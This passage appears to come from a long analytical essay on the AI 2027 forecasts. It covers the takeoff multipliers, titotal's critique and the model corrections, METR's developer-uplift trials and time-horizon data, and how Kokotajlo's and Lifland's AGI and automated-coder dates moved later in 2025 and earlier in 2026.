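The multiplier of 5 for an SC is much smaller than the speed-up in coding itself, which the authors put at about 100, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The gain comes from using chips better. A company could give its most important team all the computing power for a while (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer of them on bugs (1.2 to 2) and make each one more informative (1.1 to 1.5). The authors subtracted a little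 because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

When they extended the same method to a SAR, it gave 417. They decided this "feels too high" and used surveys instead. For the first calculation, they imagined a company whose researchers all work 30 times faster. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, and they estimated from informal polls that this would cut the gain to about 7. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and making them all as good as the best would multiply the result by 2.5. They then lowered the total to 26 to account for a lack of diversity. The second calculation used the answers of five current or former employees of AI companies and gave 24.

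This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5. The authors got that factor by asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best, then halving the answer to adapt it to their question. They had also kept the first method's result for an SC after rejecting its result for a SAR, although they acknowledged that the high SAR figure was a reason to doubt the method.

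The 19-year step reflects their assumption that ideas get harder to find. They assumed that it takes 10 years' worth of research to reach an AI as good as a median company researcher and five more to reach a SAR, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next jump in ability is twice as large, so total research must grow by that factor twice, to 15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years' worth, which is 19 more.

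The model estimated that the last step, to superintelligence, would take between 2.4 years and a million years if only humans did the research (80% interval). Even assuming a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, the resulting interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The scenario's nine-month takeoff was somewhat faster than the model's median but well within that interval.

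### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, based on its code and text. AI Futures Project accepted several of the technical points in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that winter, but rejected the verdict that the model was bad.

The first criticism concerned the shape of the superexponential curve. With the April figures, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever its length today. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for an SC was still mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

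Lifland replied that it is a mistake to change only the starting horizon, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If today's AI had a horizon of nanoseconds, its doublings would be slower now and would reach 4.5 months only when the horizon reached 15 minutes. This reading of the curve is consistent and answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that the date depends mostly on the current doubling time and the 10% reduction per doubling, which the forecasters had picked without much study of alternatives. With Lifland's ten-year threshold, a 10% reduction gives 37 months, a 5% reduction gives 51, and a 15% reduction gives 28. The April model gave the 10% figure no range of uncertainty.

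titotal also found the arguments for any such curve thin. One of them, in a footnote, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the authors withdrew it. They conceded that their thinking had been "underdeveloped", yet concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. Their main argument, which METR had also made in its original study, was that the trend has to bend eventually if AI is ever to beat people at tasks of every length. They added that very long projects draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those should improve at long tasks of every kind.

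Neither argument establishes when the bend begins. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how much harder some doublings were than others, without first checking what his answers implied for the curve. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 30% when he compared weeks with years. He concluded that the model's curve bent too sharply at short horizons relative to long ones. titotal also questioned the curve at long horizons. Under the April settings, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI, and it is hard to see what could change in an AI system so quickly at an ordinary pace of research.

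The model's fit to the past was worse. titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it put the multiplier below 1 in earlier years. The multiplier compares the speed of research with AI to its speed without AI, so a value below 1 would mean that AI tools had slowed research down, which the authors had never intended. The coding error described above caused this. Correcting it moved the time-horizon model's median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve match METR's older data much better, which the authors put down largely to luck, since they had not tested the model against the past before publishing. The constant-doubling curve then matched the oldest data worse, as expected, because it used a doubling time of 4.5 months when the long-run figure was seven.

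*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal was right to probe the gaps but in several places demanded too close a match with past data. The AI Futures Project likewise gave little weight to the earliest points, because METR had measured the older models on a different set of very short tasks. Still, running the model backwards was justified whatever one thinks of the oldest data, because it exposed an error that its authors had missed.

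In a critique of the gaps model, titotal wrote that the forecasters had guessed the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve before fitting it, and had then replaced the result with their own dates. The forecasters defended both uses of judgement but largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. They left it out of the model that replaced this one in December 2025.

AI Futures Project also apologised for a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons. Its curve did not come from the timelines model and contained a separate bug. The curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. AI Futures Project argued that the graph had understated their case, because new AI results would have looked further ahead of the model's actual predictions than of the curve.

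The group paid $500 each to titotal and to another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems they had found and a few smaller ones moved the time-horizon model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors called a correction of this size normal in a young field. A 30% probability still supported their claim that 2027 was plausible, but it did not justify the impression of precision that many readers had taken from the simulations and graphs. In December the authors added a notice to both supplements that the forecasts relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

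Behind their technical dispute, titotal and the authors disagreed about whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it, and got dates for an SC that ranged from within a year to never. titotal concluded that people should look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors liked the six curves and agreed with the advice, but said that such a plan has to work if AGI comes soon. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, even if they never write down a date. He thought a flawed model combined with intuition was a better guide than intuition alone.

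## May 2025 to January 2026: why the dates moved later

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI (in the sense of TED-AI) moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half. AI Futures Project later listed the steps, with some of the reasons:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the April model and a METR experiment on programmers |
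| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Broad agreement with another forecaster's reaction to GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | For Lifland, early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, plus each man's own adjustments |

The corrections followed titotal's critique. The METR experiment provided new evidence about how much AI helps the people who build it, an input the April forecast had relied on heavily.

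### METR's trial of AI coding tools

Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress about 10% faster. Earlier experiments had reported that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks such as writing a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's test of AI on real work. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI at all. METR paid them $150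 an hour and had them record their screens.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, many unwritten. The developers' close knowledge of their own code helps explain how a model with a time horizon of about an hour could fail to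 speed them up, because METR's horizons compare AI with people who are new to the code.

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the trial, and thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also did not cover AI companies' staff. The main lesson for forecasters was that programmers could be wrong about whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of that year was then about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

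METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and that 47 new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect. The estimates were also unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

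A survey by METR (2026) the following May again relied on self-reports. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. The slowdown finding that contributed to Lifland's revision in July 2025 was therefore sound, but it applied to tools that programmers had largely stopped using by the end of that year.

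### Time horizons after GPT-5

METR's other main measurement gave less reason to move dates later. In its report on the summer of 2025, METR (2025) thought that AI might recently have been advancing even faster than the long-term trend. These were its first estimates for the models that followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
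| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Spring 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94 minutes) | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (about 1 to 5 hours) | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes (about 1 to 6 hours) | About 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours) | 27 minutes |

Anthropic released the first and last of these models nine months apart. In that time the 50% horizon grew fivefold, doubling about every four months, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Opus 4.5 did unusually well on long tasks for a model that still failed many short ones, so its 50% horizon was more than ten times its 80% horizon. The April model used the 80% horizon and had assumed it would double every 4.5 months, so progress was slow by that measure. AI Futures Project acknowledged that this choice left out Opus 4.5's strong result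 at 50%.

METR did not think automated research was close. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that AI with such a horizon was unlikely to make AI research ten times faster. With a tenfold speed-up, people would have only a tenth of the time they used to spend on the work, and in at least some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code alone takes longer than that. Engineering would therefore have to run almost without supervision, and an AI that fails a fifth of its day-long tasks is not reliable enough for that.

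In late January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks for measuring time horizons. It had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend became steeper because older models scored lower and newer ones scored higher. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no new model was added. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

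*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) adjusted for the new tasks and compared the 80% horizon with the path that the scenario required. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the widely shared graph, which contained a bug. Anyone who checked new results against the graph during 2025 would therefore have thought that AI was falling well behind the forecast when it was keeping pace.

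Matching it in 2026 would be much harder than in 2025, however. The same run of the model predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from half an hour would take nearly eight doublings in a year. The predicted curve looks ordinary before it steepens, so a year of early data is little evidence of whether the steepening will happen.

The scenario's other numerical predictions did worse on average. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The group estimated overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged.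 Taking each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of them were about computing power. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Other forecasters had also predicted higher benchmark scores than AI systems achieved. An Epoch AI analysis of predictions for 2025 nevertheless advised that forecasters as a group should not change their views much. It noted that people who expect similar benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean for real work.

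In August 2025, Kokotajlo endorsed the general direction of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt wrote that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible but had not seen it. Most of the ways AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 now seemed to him to need a trend-breaking breakthrough. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he also wrote that he expected Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be plainly wrong by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029. In November he posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

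Forecasters can reasonably move a date later when progress is slower than they hoped, even if the long-run trend holds. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had both assigned a meaningful probability to a sharp acceleration in 2025, and each month without one ruled out some of the earliest dates in their forecasts.

### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It uses the same equations from current AI to the limits of intelligence, but different parts of the equations matter at different times, and the group describes three stages.

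The first stage ends when AI fully automates coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder (AC) would need, as the April model did for a superhuman coder. The trend can bend downward if growth in chips, money or researchers slows, and upward if AI speeds up research or if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The date of AC still depends on two uncertain choices, the shape of the curve and the horizon required. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether AC would need a horizon of a hundred years. With his settings, replacing the upward-bending curve with a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the plain exponential gave 2030.

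In the second stage, AI acquires research taste. Further gains in coding soon help little because the company has limited chips for running experiments, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much the chip shortage limits the automated coders. The stage ends when AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

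The third stage is the feedback loop, in which AI improves AI while new ideas get harder to find. To see which effect is stronger, the group asks what would happen if only taste improved, with no new chips and no better coding. The ratio *b* is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *b* is 0.7, the next two take 8.4 and 5.9 months, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. If *b* is 1.2, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and the explosion fades.

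The April takeoff forecast had in effect assumed a *b* of about 0.7. The new model's middle settings, based on Lifland's estimates, gave 1.2. Most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at taste, which the group based on how long AI had taken to pass through the human range at other skills. This estimate was indirect, and nobody had measured the rate itself, so the group's uncertainty was wide. In its simulations, *b* was below 1 in 38% of runs and below 0.7 in 17%. A *b* above 1 makes a takeoff lasting months less likely and one lasting years more likely, but superintelligence remains possible because the full model also includes growing supplies of chips.

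### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's middle settings, the April time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027, assuming a bending curve. The new model gave December 2031. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
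| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the April settings predicted | 0.6 years |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years |

The largest item combines two corrections. The first added the diminishing returns that the April model had left out. Suppose that each step forward takes twice as much total research as the one before. If research effort is already growing exponentially, doubling it once brings progress forward by one step, and then the pace returns to what it was. AI help still matters, but it has to keep growing to keep progress fast. The second correction lowered the April model's estimate of how much half-finished coding AI would help, which had been too high. The bug described earlier caused half of that excess, and an optimistic assumption about how the help would build up caused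 the rest.

About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the model's structure, and only 0.6 came directly from new data on AI's abilities. The remaining 1.4 came from revised estimates, including projections of chip supply and hiring, which mix data with judgement. Even the 0.6 was uncertain, because a few weeks later the group used METR's new tasks and found the 80% horizon on pace for the scenario. Most of the revision would have been equally justified in April 2025 if anyone had noticed the problems then.

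The change also looks large because the group compared the new model with the simpler of the two April models, which gave earlier dates. Lifland had put more weight on the other, the gaps model, whose median was December 2028. Measured from that date, the delay was about three years. If the April curve is a plain exponential, the delay is three and a quarter years. The group's range of "about 3-5 years" comes from these different comparisons.

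### What the authors themselves believed

Both men adjusted the model's output. In Lifland's simulations the median for AC was late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032 because he expected the model to have undiscovered flaws and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model allowed for. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. For TED-AI he chose a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design, builds chip factories and automates the wider economy.

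Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029, matching his run of the model. The model conflicted with his own sense that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, and he mostly sided with the model. He widened the range in both directions, to a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He was not convinced that the faster trend since 2024 meant the curve had started to bend upward. Companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns tasks by trial and error, and he expected that growth to slow once it took up most of their training compute.

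As a rough check, he also extrapolated revenue. Leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Nobody in the group thought the trend was bound to continue, but it gave a date close to theirs without using time horizons.

Kokotajlo added that he had private information suggesting somewhat earlier dates, and that he expected to revise his forecast in that direction within one to three months. A forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should normally make part of that change immediately. But Kokotajlo left his median unchanged, partly to err on the side of caution. In April 2026, he moved it to an earlier date.

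### "From 2027 to 2034"

Newspapers reported the new model in January 2026 as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in late 2027. TechCentral.ie reported the same change. The Independent also described the delay as about three years and quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030", without explaining how these fitted with 2034.

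The AI Futures Project's correction, that the papers had compared an old most likely year with a different statistic from the new model, is right. The 2034 figure was not even the new model's median. It came from a single run with every input at its middle value, which can differ a good deal from the middle of thousands of runs with varied inputs. Lifland's simulations implied a median of about mid-2036 for TED-AI, yet the single run reached superintelligence, a harder milestone, in 2034. Comparing like with like gives smaller changes:

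| What changed | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspapers' comparison for superintelligence | Late 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
| Model run with middle settings, for SC | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |

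The correction was about the forecasters' beliefs, which the papers got wrong by a factor of two or more. The papers were more accurate about the model, whose forecast had moved by several years. A reader who had taken the April simulations at face value had good reason to feel that the forecast had changed a lot.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also objected to reports that they had been confident of 2027. Those reports were wrong, and the supplement to the scenario listed their later medians. But the year was in the title, and the opening lines called the scenario "our best guess", which most people would assume covered the date. They added the note about most likely years and medians only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. In August 2026, Lifland still told AXRP that the scenario showed what they thought most likely, and that one could debate "whether that means the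 median or the mode or whatever".

The project's history helps explain the confusion. When the group began its first draft in January 2024, the median forecast of Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, because he was persuaded by Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps argument, but the scenario kept the earlier date. Setting a scenario in the most likely year is reasonable, since a story has to happen at some particular time. But that year is a poor title for a forecast when one co-author's median is three years later, and the group could have prevented much of the misreading by printing the medians on the front page.

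Over nine months, the two men's median dates for AGI moved later by three to five months for every month that passed. That change would still have been news if the headline had been accurate.

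## February to October 2026: why the dates moved earlier again

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) about two years earlier, after moving their dates later for most of 2025. Brendan Halstead, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, published his first forecast in August.

| Median for AC | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
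|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

New data explains more of this shift to earlier dates than it did of the 2025 delay. But by August, the forecasts depended most on coding uplift, which nobody had measured well.

### Grading the scenario

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A prediction got a multiplier of 0.5 if growth that took six months in the scenario took a year in reality. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions it graded were about computing power. It averaged within categories first so that those seven would not dominate, because its forecasters were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. The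 result was 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average.

The group converts a grade into dates by dividing the time between the scenario's publication and each event by the graded pace. For example, an event set for the start of 2027 comes 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and arrive in late 2027, while at 75% it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. Superintelligence, due in December 2027 in the scenario, would arrive in mid-2029 at 65% and in late 2028 at 75%.

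The scenario did worst on how much AI speeds up AI research. The group estimated that this had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. METR's first trial, published after the scenario, had led the group to lower its estimate for early 2025. Most of the shortfall came from that lower starting point, and growth over the year was roughly as predicted. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project said the low grade was arguably unfair for this reason, and added, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift." One reader pointed out that users of Claude Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%.

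It is fair to distinguish the level of uplift from its growth, but a forecast of dates depends on both. If uplift starts lower than expected and grows at the expected rate, it reaches any given level later.

Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. Companies advertised AI personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents spread quickly. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, rather than three to nine months as in the story. Computing power grew mostly on schedule. However, AI Futures Project estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

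The group raised its grade to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. By then AI companies' revenue was well ahead of what the scenario had predicted. The February and August grades aren't strictly comparable, because Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

The story had begun to diverge from events. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips. The group thought it would have heard if this had happened. By then, OpenBrain can also keep out major criminal hacking groups, and the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the group had chosen to track.

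### April: faster doublings and a lower bar

In April Kokotajlo revised his forecast, as he had expected to. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's enlarged task set, where three newly tested models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) stayed on the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one. Lifland cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months.

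A rough calculation separates the two changes. Suppose that AI's 80% horizon is half an hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and every doubling takes the same time:

| Doubling time | Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 13.6 | 75 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 13.6 | 54 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 12.0 | 48 months |

The faster doubling time brings AC forward by about 20 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by only about 18 months in total. In his version of the model, doublings get shorter and AI speeds up research, so AC was already closer and its date had less room to move earlier.

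Most of the April revision therefore came from data, but the data needed interpretation. In December Kokotajlo had suspected that the fast trend would fade once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning as quickly. Three more models that fit the trend were evidence against this but did not rule it out.

The group also cited Anthropic's revenue, which was still growing about tenfold a year. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Finally, some researchers whom the group respected at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody inside the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The argument is sound but weak, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely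 to work at such companies.

Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, was also surprised by how fast AI improved. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given a little less than 20 hours. Within two months, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for its predecessor, and Cotra called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative". But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5.3 hours, so the improvement could have been anything from almost none to a huge jump. Time horizons had done more than any other measure to bring the dates forward, but METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models.

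### Greenblatt's error about easily checked tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, whose reaction to GPT-5 in 2025 had helped move Kokotajlo's date later, reversed direction in February and March 2026. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his reasons ("SWE" is software engineering).

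He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. He now estimated about 20 times, at least for tasks that needed few new ideas, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. That would put the horizon for such tasks between a month and several years.

Part of his evidence came from his own trials of AI agents on two software projects, which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. With one or two hours of written instructions and a few reminders from him, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality. The agents could write a set of tests, run them, fix whatever failed and repeat. A bad decision did little lasting damage because a later test would usually expose it.

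An AI that can always notice and repair its mistakes has no limit on the length of task it can complete. Greenblatt concluded that the horizon for these tasks was already growing superexponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed such growth in April 2025 with little data to support it, and Greenblatt had now found an example, though only for one type of work.

AI research consists mostly of other types of task. Experiments can be very expensive, and someone has to decide which are worth running. When Greenblatt gave his agents a research problem that people had already worked on extensively, the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They picked poor ideas, spent too long on small adjustments and wasted computing power. He thought that, at the current rate, AI was at least several years from matching the research taste of top experts. A commenter on *AIs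 can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that the big software projects may have gone well partly because they divide easily into pieces that workers can do without understanding the whole. If so, the success might not carry over to research projects that are harder to divide.

Greenblatt's median for "parity" in AI research was early 2031. Parity means that a company would be better off firing all its AI researchers and engineers than going back to the AI of 2020, which is easier to reach than full automation. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030. Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable. In the week before publication, he had changed them to somewhat later dates.

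He also explained why subtracting one median from another does not give the length of a takeoff. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years after his median for parity, but he expected the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up over several steps, which pushes the later median further out. He also thought the next step would probably be quick if parity came early.

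### August: dating AC by uplift

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stopped relying on time horizons alone, because the dates still depended heavily on guesses about the curve's shape and the horizon required. Estimates of the required horizon could easily change, as Kokotajlo's had in April, when he cut his from three years to one. The group added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue. Each forecaster decided how much weight to give each method.

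The group preferred uplift and published a simple version of the method with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AC arrived. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

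Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for current uplift was a compromise between conflicting sources. METR's second experiment had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

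The doubling time also came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model at the time of the later survey, was unusually good for its date. Anthropic's long-run trend would have taken longer to reach that level, and adjusting for this gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The full model gave an uplift of 32 at AC, but he lowered it to 20 because the model ignored work that AI can do less efficiently than people.

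Changing one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time gives these dates:

| Change | Time until AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 7 months | 30 months | February 2029 |
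| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

If uplift was actually 1.2, the top of METR's experimental range, AC comes a year later than Kokotajlo's figures imply. The uplift required for AC matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. With time horizons, Kokotajlo had once wondered whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years, which are ten doublings apart. The group had good reason to prefer uplift to time horizons on this point.

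Its data on uplift were worse, however. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged that Anthropic's staff probably exaggerated their uplift, but argued that this would affect the doubling time only if the exaggeration was growing. That is true only if the first survey reflected some real speed-up. A reported uplift of 1.25 equals a 20% saving of time, which is what the programmers in METR's first trial believed they had gained when AI had actually slowed them down. If the true uplift at Anthropic was close to 1, uplift minus one was close to zero, and any growth rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

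METR's May survey provides a rough check. Its respondents reported a rise from 1.3 to 2 in a year, which implies a doubling time of about seven months and puts AC in early 2029. However, they were estimating the value of their work rather than their coding speed. The group had no outside estimate of the speed-up inside a leading company until METR assessed Anthropic in November.

### The full model and the three methods

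In the full model, uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially at first and faster as AC approaches. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, there would always be some important coding that people did better. The growth rate of effective compute also varies with chip supply, hiring and AI's help with research.

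The revenue method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. Lifland and colleagues expected revenue growth to slow soon and set the current rate at five- to sevenfold a year. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. The method uses published figures, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research.

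With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. Adjusting the scenario's dates for slower progress also gave a similar answer, with AC arriving in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo chose his inputs before working out the results, and their agreement made him somewhat more confident. He adopted the model's date but moved it one month earlier to account for the scenario's grade.

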